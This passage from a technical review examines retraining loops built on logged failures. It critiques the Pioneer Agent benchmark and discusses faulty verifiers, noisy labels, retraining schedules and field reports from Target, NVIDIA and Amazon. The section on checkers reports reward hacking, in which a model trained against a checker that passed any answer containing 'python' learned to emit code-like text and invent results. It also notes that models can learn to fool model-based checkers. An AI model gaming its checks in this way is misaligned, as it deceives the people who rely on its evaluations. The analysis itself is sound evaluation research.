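The records arrive in three stages, usually of about 500 records each, and the share of harmful records rises from 15% to 25% to 40%. The benchmark sets aside 30% of each stage for a common test set. The simpler method, unfiltered retraining, trains once per stage on all the other records. To imitate careless review, the simulation leaves about 30% of the noisy failures uncorrected, so the model trains on its own wrong answers. It also gives about half of the harmful examples a wrong correction. Pioneer Agent discards examples it classifies as harmful, can train twice per stage, and returns to the previous model if the new one scores lower.

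| Task | Unfiltered, before noisy logs | Unfiltered, after stage 3 | Pioneer Agent, before noisy logs | Pioneer Agent, best | Gap before | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3 8B | 71.6 | 64.7 | 75.9 | 81.2 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.8 | 14.5 | 27.8 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 20.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.9 | 55.8 | 74.2 | 78.4 | 21.3 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 34.0 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
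| HumanEval | 74.4 | 72.5 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 14.6 | 17.8 |
| XSum (ROUGE-2) | 10.9 | 6.5 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 28.0 | 36.6 |
| SAMSum (ROUGE-2) | 21.7 | 16.8 | 35.6 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

The largest drop in score after unfiltered retraining was 6.9 points, on GSM8K with Qwen3. The score fell by 0.9 points on TriviaQA and rose by 2.9 on ARC-Challenge. The paper's abstract wrongly says that unfiltered retraining "degrades by up to 43 points", a figure that is actually the final gap between the two methods on TriviaQA.

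Most of the TriviaQA gap existed before either method had used any noisy logs, so harmful examples can't have caused that part. The two methods must have differed in something else, such as the choice of clean examples or the training settings. A larger share of harmful data also didn't always lower scores further. On GSM8K with Qwen3, the score for unfiltered retraining dropped to 62.6% after the first stage, then recovered slightly to 63.3% and 64.7% as the harmful share grew.

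The rules also favoured Pioneer Agent, because only it could try again or go back to an earlier model. If unfiltered retraining could also have kept its best model, it would have stayed at 71.6% on GSM8K with Qwen3, and the final gap would have been 9.6 points instead of 16.5.

Extra attempts can also raise a score by luck. Atreja and colleagues write that the agent's curve is "monotone or flat by design", which implies that the agent chose between models by their scores on the reported test set. It had up to seven models to choose from, one trained on clean data and two per stage. If seven models with a true accuracy of 73.5% were tested on 450 questions and made independent errors, the best would score about 2.8 points higher than the first on average. Pioneer Agent gained 2.6 points on TriviaQA. Real models share many errors, so the gain from luck would be smaller, but 2.6 points is still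 weak evidence that the agent learned anything from the noisy logs.

### A control with perfect corrections

In a separate experiment on GSM8K with Qwen3, every training example had a correct answer, including the harmful ones. This leaves the choice of examples as the main difference between the methods. All of them took the same test of 572 questions, some altered and some not:

| Training data | All questions | Altered | Unaltered |
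|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| Unfiltered, 40% harmful | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| Unfiltered, 60% harmful | 64.3% | 56.0% | 75.2% |
| Failures plus random clean examples | 68.5% | 58.6% | 81.7% |
| Clean examples only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| Pioneer Agent | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

Training only on clean examples beat unfiltered retraining by 6.8 points, or about 39 questions, so leaving out harmful examples helped even when their answers were right. Unfiltered retraining still beat no training by nearly 8 points.

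Pioneer Agent's model beat the model trained on clean data by one point, or about six questions. The percentages imply that the test had about 328 altered and 244 unaltered questions, and that the agent's model got nine more of the unaltered ones right and three fewer of the altered ones. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The clean-data model's slight lead on the altered questions also counts against Atreja and colleagues' suggestion that practice on messy questions made the agent's model more robust.

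The result gives a company reason to retrain on a trusted set of labelled messages as an inexpensive baseline and check whether the failure analysis improves on it. The size of the benefit won't carry over to intents or entities, because the tasks differ and the researchers chose how many harmful examples to include.

### Failures that pass on a second run

A model can seem to improve on its past failures without any training. Suppose its answers vary from run to run, and each of its 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of passing. The first run produces about 100 failures. If the same model answers those 100 messages again, about 90 will pass, and a developer who had retrained it between the runs would probably credit the training. But about 90 of the 900 messages that passed the first time would fail if rerun, so overall accuracy would stay at about 90%.

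The size of the effect depends on how many failures were close calls. If *q* is a message's chance of passing on any run, then:

share of failures that pass on a rerun = average of q × (1 − q) ÷ average of (1 − q)

Suppose instead that 880 messages always pass, 80 always fail and 40 pass half the time. Accuracy is still 90%, but a rerun appears to fix only about 10 of the 100 failures.

The effect needs some source of variation, which language models that sample their words and many LLM judges provide. Suppose a model's answers are fixed and 900 of 1,000 are right, but the judge randomly fails 5% of the right answers. The failure set then has 145 records, and grading the same outputs again would pass about 43 of them, or 29%. Rerunning a classifier such as GLiNER2, scored by exact match, normally gives the same result. Retraining it adds variation, though, because models trained from different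 random starting points can give different answers on borderline messages.

Pioneer Agent's test with newly written messages helps keep chance failures out of the training data, but they can still affect the score, which covers all the original failures, whether or not the agent confirmed them.

Rerunning the old model alongside the new one provides a control. If the old model passes 60 of its 100 earlier failures and the new one passes 90, retraining accounts for about 30 of those passes. For a fixed classifier, the control should be a model retrained on the old data from a new random start. The regression set needs the same control. If the old model fails four of its own 198 earlier passes on a rerun, a limit of two regressions would reject a model that hadn't changed. Comparing both models on a fresh random sample avoids the problem, because the messages weren't selected by their earlier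 verdicts.

### Using the same test at every gate

A test set also becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to choose a model. If ten candidates each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on 1,000 messages, the highest score will average about 91.5%. With 100 candidates, it will average about 92.4%.

The problem is worse when people use earlier scores to guide their next attempt. For example, someone could submit 100 files of random guesses on a test of 1,000 messages with two possible labels, reverse every file that scored below 50%, and then take a majority vote across all 100. The combined file would score about 60% on this test, but only 50% on new messages. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes the same risk in machine-learning contests, where participants can submit repeatedly, and argues for giving them less feedback.

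*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that updates a participant's score only if a new entry is well above that participant's previous best, so small lucky gains reveal nothing. The paper adds that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the best one so far are in effect following the same rule. This may explain why reusing a test set often does little harm. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a way to overfit the Ladder severely when the test sample is small, and proposes releasing a score calculated from random resamples instead. A regression set of 198 messages is small enough for this to be a concern.

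Pioneer Agent gets far more feedback than the Ladder would allow, because it reads the remaining failures and writes training examples for them. After a few rounds, the failure set mostly measures how well the agent has fixed those particular failures. Also testing on the previous round's evaluation set doesn't guarantee that performance never falls between rounds, contrary to what Atreja and colleagues claim, because a new model may break two messages in each set and any number outside them.

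*Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) found no sign that two decades of reusing the CoNLL-2003 test set had led NER researchers to overfit to it. The paper compares models' scores on that set with their scores on a new one. Each point gained on the old set went with about 2.7 points on the new one, whereas overfitting should have made the gains shrink. Those researchers generally trained on separate data, so we can't expect the same result from a loop that trains on the failures in its test set.

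### Checkers that reject correct answers

Many recent experiments on faulty verdicts use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers a question several times, a program checks each answer against a reference, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. A false fail does less direct harm here than in a retraining loop, because the model misses a reward for a right answer but isn't given a wrong answer to copy.

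In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers to maths problems that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were differences in wording, formatting and notation. These errors also wasted training questions, because a model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts are marked wrong and so get the same score. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts at about 50% of questions, while language models rejected all eight at only 35%.

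Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the rule rejected. Using it during training raised the average score on four maths tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from a test of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check, on which the models gained 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three tests, they gained only 0.2 and 1.6 points on average. The conditions favoured TinyV, because the researchers chose training questions that had produced false fails and used a language model to grade the 250-question test.

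*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers often mark correct answers as wrong, especially as the trained model gets stronger. It recommends adding a model-based checker where no reliable rule exists, but warns that models can learn to fool such checkers.

Little of this applies to a classifier that picks from a closed list of intents, but it applies much more to language models that write out entities, such as the ones for which a strict matching rule rejected most of the correct street addresses.

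Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that false passes did more damage than false rejections. They trained two models on sums with decimals and added errors to a perfect checker. When the checker rejected right answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up nearly as good as with the perfect checker. When it accepted any answer close to the right one, the models stopped improving early, because almost every answer passed by about step 50.

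Other false passes depended on a single word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the resulting accuracies. Training with the perfect checker reached 85.6%. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, and the model had learned to write code-like text and invent the result.

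No such magic word exists for an intent classifier, but the rule that accepted near misses has a close parallel in NER. If a partial match earns full credit, training on that score does not reward a model for learning exact entity boundaries.

### Wrong references

Wrong reference answers are the errors most relevant to a retraining loop. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct maths references with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points across five tests when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all were. A statistical correction failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped. In another study, where the errors were random, a model reached 72.0% when the verdicts on 40% of questions were reversed and 75.9% when none were.

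The first result is a reason for caution with model-written references, which often share the small model's mistakes. The numbers probably don't carry over to other models and tasks, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Qwen models can also improve for reasons unrelated to the verdicts. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths test after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the test before, since it could complete more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Models from two other families gained little or got worse. A higher score after retraining therefore doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate. A team could check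 by retraining once on shuffled verdicts and comparing the gains.

Image classification is closer to intent classification, because the model also chooses from a fixed list and learns directly from the labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests what happens when a program removes suspicious labels before retraining. The table gives average accuracies over five runs for one of the two types of network tested:

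| Source of labels | Share removed | All labels | Without suspicious labels | Without as many random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three people | 5.2% | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, one person | 12.3% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three people | 29.8% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
| Food-101N, labels from the web | 14.2% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random noise | 56.4% | 48.1% | 94.7% | 49.9% |

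The design is convincing because the random removals show that training on less data did not cause the gain. The gain was small when few labels were wrong and very large when most were. Once a model is good, its failure set can resemble the last row, because most of the recorded failures are then false fails.

Cleaning a failure set is harder than cleaning a whole dataset. The label and the deployed model disagree on every record in a failure set, so disagreement can't help identify the bad labels. The team needs a different model or a person to decide which of the two is wrong.

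*An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026), another study of images, found that cleaning mostly helped when 20% or 40% of labels were wrong. It lowered accuracy in several settings with few wrong labels, probably because the program also removed correct labels on unusual images, which a model needs to learn from.

### Models that learn from their own answers

A company without reference labels could let the model label its own messages. This can work when the errors in the existing labels are random. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) analyses a task with two classes in which each label has the same chance of being wrong. A model trained on many such labels averages out the errors, so its predictions can be more accurate than the labels. Retraining on a combination of the predictions and the original labels then raises accuracy, especially when many labels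 are wrong. The method can't remove a consistent error, because the model learns it.

In reinforcement learning, some researchers have used the model's most common answer to a question as the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths contest from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the verdicts were correct. When the majority answer to a maths problem is wrong, most of the other wrong answers differ from it, so the judge correctly marks them wrong.

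Intents don't have this advantage, because a classifier that makes a mistake tends to predict the same wrong intent each time, as GLiNER2 did with flight-status questions. The majority answer would be that wrong intent, and the judge would mark nearly every mistake as correct.

Longer training on self-generated verdicts usually harmed the model, even in maths. In one run, the share of correct verdicts fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the model's score by its own verdicts kept rising. In another, true accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Training can also do harm without lowering average accuracy. Across three models, the accuracy of single answers stayed level or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%.

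Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately instead of at random. A random sample is still the right one for measuring accuracy, so a company may need two sets of human labels.

### When retraining pays

Even with perfect verdicts, retraining is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express both costs in the same unit:

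total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

α = cost of one retraining ÷ (cost of one error × messages per period)

Suppose a bank spends $500 on each retraining, mostly on staff time for checking labels and testing, and each misread message costs $0.50. With 10,000 messages a month, α is 0.1. Retraining then saves money if it lowers the error rate by one percentage point for more than ten months, or by five points for more than two.

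Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α ÷ L)

*T* is the number of periods, and *L* is the most that the error rate can change when the training data is one period newer. If *L* is one percentage point, the bank should retrain at most eight times in a year. If each retraining costs $5,000, the limit is two.

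Researchers tested a method that forecasts future accuracy and retrains when the expected saving is large enough. On electricity price data, the best possible schedule retrained 5.6 times on average when the cost parameter α was 0.1 and never when it was 0.9. The new method retrained 2.5 and 0.1 times, respectively. ADWIN, a standard program for detecting changes in data, retrained once on average in both cases because it does not account for cost. The paper describes the new method as the best on all seven datasets, but its results show an older method slightly ahead on flight delays.

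*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simpler rule, which is to retrain when the probability that the data has changed exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. If these costs are $500 and $5,000, the threshold is 10%. The rule assumes that retraining eliminates the whole cost of an outdated model. If retraining eliminates only half of it because some labels are wrong, the threshold doubles to 20%.

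Many companies instead retrain on a schedule or when errors pass a limit. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs, with a fixed number of retrainings available in each. The table gives the accuracy of a model that stays frozen between retrainings, measured on artificial data after the right answers began to change:

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
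|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error limit did badly because it used up 66–77% of its retrainings before anything had changed. With a sudden change, its accuracy rose from 49.3% to 71.7% when each retraining took longer to deploy, because the delay blocked some of the false alarms.

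But the limit was also too tight. The model's normal error rate was 23.8%, and the alarm went off when the error rate over the last 200 predictions reached 27%. With 200 predictions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the limit was only about one standard error above normal and the alarm would go off by chance in roughly one window in seven. The experiment is therefore better evidence against limits this tight than against error limits in general.

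The same calculation applies to an intent model. If the model is 95% accurate, an alarm set at 93% would go off by chance in about one in ten windows of 200 messages, but almost never in windows of 2,000. Dasari assumed that a correct label arrives immediately after each prediction. With an automatic judge, the team would have to base the limit on the judge's normal failure rate and reset it whenever the judge or its reference labels change.

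Dasari also found that when the model updated itself after every labelled example, the choice of policy made no practically important difference in any of the 54 comparisons. That result comes from a simple linear model with correct labels. A language model that updated itself after every automatic verdict would also learn from each false fail before anyone could review it.

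## Observations of systems in use

In deployed systems, reference labels often come from staff who correct the model's output or users who react to it. These labels take little extra effort to collect because people produce them during normal work or use. But the labels are not independent of the model, because the people producing them have usually seen its answer first or reacted to its consequences.

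### Staff who see the prediction first

*AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a program that sorts citizens' letters to a government agency into complaints, applications and proposals. An operator confirms or corrects the predicted type before the letter goes to a department. The operator's decision becomes the reference label, and the agency periodically retrains the model on these labels.

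Beskorovainyi first tested the model on 1,500 letters. Operators had labelled them during routine work, and three experts had corrected the labels. The model matched the corrected labels on 78% of the letters, and individual operators matched them on 67%. After several rounds of retraining, operators checked a sample of the system's live classifications and judged more than 95% correct, but they could see the category the system had assigned. Beskorovainyi does not give the sample size and says the 95% figure is not comparable with the 78%.

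Operators agreed with the experts on only about 67% of letters, which makes the audit result hard to interpret. A model that always gave the experts' answer would match labels the operators chose independently at the same rate. The operators in the audit must therefore have applied a looser standard, unless they had become much better at the task. They may have accepted any category that seemed defensible, or confirmed what was on the screen. Even if retraining had not improved the model, operators who accepted every right category and 77% of the wrong ones would have judged 95% of the model's answers correct.

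Careless confirmations also affect retraining. Suppose the model gets 780 of 1,000 letters right, and operators notice and correct half of the 220 mistakes:

| Operator's action | Letters | Wrong final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the prediction | 890 | 110 |
| Corrected the prediction | 110 | 0 |

Scoring by exact match against the final labels would give an accuracy of 89% instead of 78%. All 110 wrong labels repeat the model's mistakes, so retraining on them would reinforce those mistakes.

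According to Beskorovainyi, the most useful engineering decision in the project was to log every field before and after the operator touches it. If the database keeps only the final category, a confirmed "complaint" looks the same as one that an operator changed from "application". A correction is better evidence than a confirmation, because the operator must have considered the letter and disagreed with the model. With the log, the agency can give corrections more weight, find operators who never change anything, and have experts recheck some confirmations. In the example above, a random sample of 200 confirmations would contain about 25 wrong ones.

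The agency could also measure the effect of showing the prediction by hiding it for a random sample of letters. If operators changed 5% of the predictions they saw but chose a different label for 30% of the hidden ones, showing the prediction would have raised their agreement with the model from 70% to 95%. Experts would still have to decide which label was correct when an operator's choice differed from a hidden prediction.

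Some errors would remain even with better labels, because two of the categories, applications and complaints, overlap. The law defines an application broadly enough to include reports of violations, which can also be grounds for a complaint. Confusions between the two accounted for 158 of the model's 330 test errors (48%). Merging them would raise measured accuracy from 78% to 88.5% without changing the model, but the agency may be legally required to distinguish them. Beskorovainyi read 100 of the errors and found that 42 of the letters had two purposes, such as reporting a broken lift and asking for its repair. The experts had to choose one label for each letter, and exact match gave no credit for the other. Beskorovainyi expects more progress from allowing several labels per letter than from using a larger model.

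### A monitoring system with limited reviewers

The US retailer Target uses a language model to look for bad product recommendations, such as diapers suggested to someone viewing beer. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe in *MOSS* how the model rates each recommendation from 1 to 10 and raises an alert at 3 or below. To test the model, two experts labelled product pairs without seeing its ratings, and a third settled their disagreements.

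The version in use has a lower F1 than an earlier version with a different prompt. F1 here measures how well the alerts match the experts' labels and has nothing to do with entities. The published precision and recall imply these counts for the 77 bad recommendations in the main comparison:

| Prompt | Alerts | Bad recommendations found | False alerts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 101 | 58 | 43 | 0.652 |
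| In use | 85 | 45 | 40 | 0.556 |

Nesen and colleagues give the number of alerts as one reason for the change, because people have to review them. The system runs every four hours, and in one production run it rated 1,773 recommendations and raised about 500 alerts.

The new prompt produced 16 fewer alerts but also caught 13 fewer real problems. If reviewers had time for only 85 alerts, they could have read a random 85 of the original 101 and found about 49 bad recommendations, four more than with the new prompt. On this test, limited staff time alone does not justify the new prompt.

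The other two reasons are stronger. Software can read the new prompt's output more reliably, and the prompt works better for related products, which make up 60% of the production run. With the best threshold for each prompt, precision on these products rose from 0.674 to 0.757. Recall on substitutes, however, fell by half, from 0.632 to 0.316. A company that uses one judge prompt for every kind of output can therefore improve results on the common cases but miss many of the errors in a rarer one.

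Reviewers were more generous when they started from alerts. They considered 98 of 116 alerts from the original prompt worth acting on, but only 65 met the definition the blinded experts had used. Nesen and colleagues attribute the gap to the reviewers' broader criterion, which included borderline cases. Seeing that the system had raised an alert may also have influenced the reviewers.

For special offers, reviewers confirmed 94 of 113 suspicious cases, but they looked only at cases the system had flagged. The resulting 83% is the precision of the alerts and does not measure how many bad offers the system missed.

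MOSS helped Target find two real software defects. In one, the software filled up recommendation lists with unsuitable products, such as an adult horror novel next to a children's book. In an offline test on 99 products, the share of recommendations that triggered an alert fell from 41.6% to 9.8% after a proposed fix. The same language model judged both versions, so the size of the improvement depends on its ratings.

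### A large model that judges a small one

A Romanian agency that funds rural development has an assistant that drafts answers to technical support requests. In *RAGAL*, Mușetoiu (2026) reports how a model with 744 billion parameters judged these drafts by comparing them with what technicians had done to resolve each request. No data could leave the agency, so the model ran on an ordinary processor and took about nine minutes per verdict.

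The first scoring instructions had the judge compare the draft with the technician's actions. Because the assistant can only propose actions, the judge treated many reasonable proposals as false claims and reported a hallucination rate of 60%. A human check of 20 verdicts revealed the problem, and Mușetoiu rewrote the instructions and restarted the test. Without that check, the agency could have spent weeks retraining the assistant because of a fault in the judge.

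A human check of the judge's first 21 verdicts under the new instructions found about 76% (16 of 21) sound, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 92%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 280 checked verdicts, more than the 151 in the whole test. The 21 were not a random sample, and Mușetoiu does not say who checked them.

People eventually checked 45 of the 151 verdicts, focusing on the highest and lowest scores. They overturned three of the five verdicts of outright disagreement with the technician. In some low-scoring cases, the assistant had reproduced the real solution almost word for word. A loop that retrained on the lowest-scoring cases would have treated some of the assistant's best answers as failures. Mușetoiu therefore requires a person to confirm any single verdict before anyone acts on it, and uses averages only to decide where to look.

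The judge rated 96% of the drafts for past requests as at least partly in line with the technician's solution, but this figure probably overstates how well the assistant handles new requests. The assistant searches an archive of resolved requests, and for 95% of the test cases its top three sources included the archive entry for the test request itself. That entry contained the reference solution, which the archive would not have for a new request.

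After the assistant was given the full text of each archived request, its drafts for 27 requests contained 83% of the database names and procedures in the real solutions, up from 46%. A simple string comparison detected this improvement, but the scores from the large model used as a judge did not rise, partly because they were already near the maximum. However, the string comparison mostly measures how much of the archived solution the assistant copied, so, like the judge's scores, it is less informative about new requests.

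### NVIDIA's internal assistant

NVIDIA's assistant for employees first uses a router, a model that performs a form of intent classification, to send each question to one of seven specialised systems, such as those for holidays or company policies. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, retrained the router using employees' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the assistant's answers. They collected 729 positive and 495 negative ratings in three months. Employees asked about 2,000 questions a week and rated only about 5% of the answers.

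Shukla and colleagues traced only 26 of 495 negative ratings (5.25%) to the router choosing the wrong system. They estimate that a step that rewrites the question caused another 3.2%. The rest had other causes, such as poor document search. If the team had counted every negative rating as a routing failure, about 19 of every 20 entries in the failure set would have been mislabeled.

A language model then flagged 140 questions as misrouted, but only 32 were actually misrouted. The paper describes the model as "accurately detecting routing errors at a rate of 77%" without showing the calculation. However, 77% of the flags (108 of 140) were mistaken, which suggests that the paper reported the error rate as the accuracy. Subject experts supplied corrections, and only the 32 confirmed cases went into the new dataset. Retraining on all 140 flags would have added more than three wrong corrections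 for each right one.

The main result is that a model with 8 billion parameters matched the old router's accuracy of 96%, although the old one had 70 billion parameters and took about three times as long per question. The 96% may follow from how the team built the dataset. It combined the 32 corrections with 729 "original" examples, the same number as the positive ratings. If the reference label for those 729 was the system that the old router had chosen, the old router was right on all of them by definition:

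729 ÷ (729 + 32) = 95.8%

On such a test, the new router could also reach about 96% by copying the old one, including its mistakes. Shukla and colleagues show one misrouted question about vacation days that the new router handles correctly, but they don't report its accuracy across the corrected cases. The evidence that the new router is cheaper and faster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the loop reduced routing errors. NVIDIA also sells the software used for the retraining.

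### Errors that users do not report

Amazon had earlier used customer behaviour to repair requests that Alexa misunderstood. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) grouped requests made within 45 seconds of each other and looked for rephrasings that many customers shared. For example, Alexa finds nothing for "play maj and dragons", and many customers then say "play imagine dragons". The system learns to replace the first request with the second before interpreting it.

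It makes the replacement if customers are more likely to succeed through the new wording than with the original. In the simplest case:

score of a rewrite = chance that customers move to it × chance that it then succeeds

If 60% of customers switch to "play imagine dragons" and 90% of those are satisfied, the score is 0.54. If the original wording succeeds only 5% of the time, the system uses the rewrite.

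No person labels success. The system infers a failure if the customer interrupts Alexa or gives up after an error message, and it counts everything else as a success. Several kinds of mistakes therefore leave no trace:

- The customer doesn't notice, for example because Alexa plays a different recording of the right song.
- The customer notices but puts up with it.
- The customer has no way to know, as with a wrong answer to a factual question.
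- The customer complains or tries again after the system has stopped looking.

A company that sorts messages in the background has even less evidence of its model's errors. If a bank's model labels a fraud report as a general complaint, the customer may get a confirmation and never learn about the mistake. Customers may also never learn of errors in names that software extracts into a database they don't see.

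Mistakes that customers don't notice can make a worse model look better. Suppose customers notice and correct all 50 of one model's mistakes, but notice only 30 of another model's 70. A judge that relies on complaints would choose the second model.

Customers can also rephrase because they have changed their minds. Alexa learned to replace requests for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" with requests for "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that requests for "Carter Five" had often failed for a while, so customers asked for something similar instead.

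The 2019 study has unusually good checks for a report from the field. Annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites correct, with 12 improvements for every rewrite that made things worse. Amazon then ran a controlled test for more than two weeks, with rewriting on for only some of the traffic, and rewriting lowered the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. These results are strong evidence of fewer visible failures, but they can't show whether silent errors became more or less common, because the annotators saw only rewritten requests and another trained model counted the failures from what customers and Alexa had said.

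A successful repair also changes the data for the next round of learning. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Alexa misheard a request as "play theme" and learned to rewrite it as "play team by Lorde". Customers stopped complaining, so "play theme" now looked like a request that worked. The next version dropped the rewrite, the error returned, and customers began to rephrase again, which restarted the cycle.

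The researchers compared how often a request succeeded with and without the rewrite, and kept the rewrite only to the extent that it helped. Crediting the rewrite with every later success doesn't solve the problem, because a bad rewrite can then make a good request look faulty. On a test set labelled partly by models and partly by people, the researchers' method reduced failures by up to 31%.

Any company that learns from customers' reactions has to record which version of an answer each customer received. It also needs to leave a repair switched off for a small share of traffic, or it will eventually have no recent data on what happens without the repair.

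### What engineers describe in interviews

Interviews cover everyday practice that companies rarely publish. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022. One, at a small finance company, said that feedback always came at least two weeks late, if it came at all. Another company paid freelancers to label about 20 examples a day, or about 600 a month. If the examples are a random sample, a month of labels is enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 2.4 percentage points.

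Few interviewees described a fully automatic loop. At one company, three people met every week to go through all the failed predictions, and analysts then collected more examples like them. Teams often retrained models on a schedule. Nobody reported a scientific method for setting it, and one engineer described the choice as "finger to the wind". Engineers also reviewed results by hand before a new model reached more customers. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action.

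Some errors never led to retraining. An entity-recognition model kept missing the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. The engineer added a rule that looked for similar strings, because retraining would have meant relabelling the training data. Such a rule fixes the problem quickly, but it complicates later scoring. If the log stores only the final output, the model's mistakes on the name will no longer appear in the failure set, so the team can't tell when it could safely remove the rule.

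*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent interviews with 19 practitioners about products built on large language models. Many collected evaluation results but could not turn them into improvements. They often couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure. NVIDIA's negative ratings are an example of this problem. A single intent classifier is easier to diagnose because its input and output are in the log, although a wrong label still looks the same as a wrong prediction.

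Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) also found that human review was common in a larger survey, *Measuring Agents in Production*. They gathered data on 86 AI agents in use or in pilot tests and interviewed 20 teams. They report that 74% relied mainly on people for evaluation and 70% used existing models without retraining them. These agents mostly do more varied work than sorting messages, and the researchers recruited many participants through their own networks, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many companies run retraining loops on small models.

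### Missing comparison groups

Even accurate field reports rarely show whether a system caused an improvement. At the government agency, the average time to handle a letter fell from 22.5 to 10.25 minutes with the classifier. Beskorovainyi doesn't report how many letters were timed or how. The letters in the two groups may have differed, or staff may have gained experience. The saving is large enough that the classifier probably caused some of it, but measuring how much would require randomly assigning letters to be handled with or without the classifier.

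A rise in accuracy after a retrained model goes live doesn't establish that retraining caused it, because customers may have started asking easier questions or the reference labels may have changed. Amazon's controlled test avoided this problem, but such tests are rare. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use.

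Published cases are also a selected group, because a company that abandons a retraining loop after a month has little reason to write about it, and one that succeeds can choose which results to report. The writers usually have an interest in the system's success as well. Beskorovainyi led the development of the commercial product, Mușetoiu works in the Romanian agency's IT department, and the teams at Target, NVIDIA and Amazon evaluated their own employers' systems. Their claims of improvement need outside confirmation, but their reports of false flags, missed problems and returning errors are more credible because these findings do not help to promote the systems.

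A company can compare an old and a new classifier fairly while using only one model's answers to serve customers. It can run both models on the same messages and send the disagreements to people who don't know which model gave which answer. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those messages don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 5% of 10,000 messages, people have to label only 500 to find out which model is more accurate and by how much.
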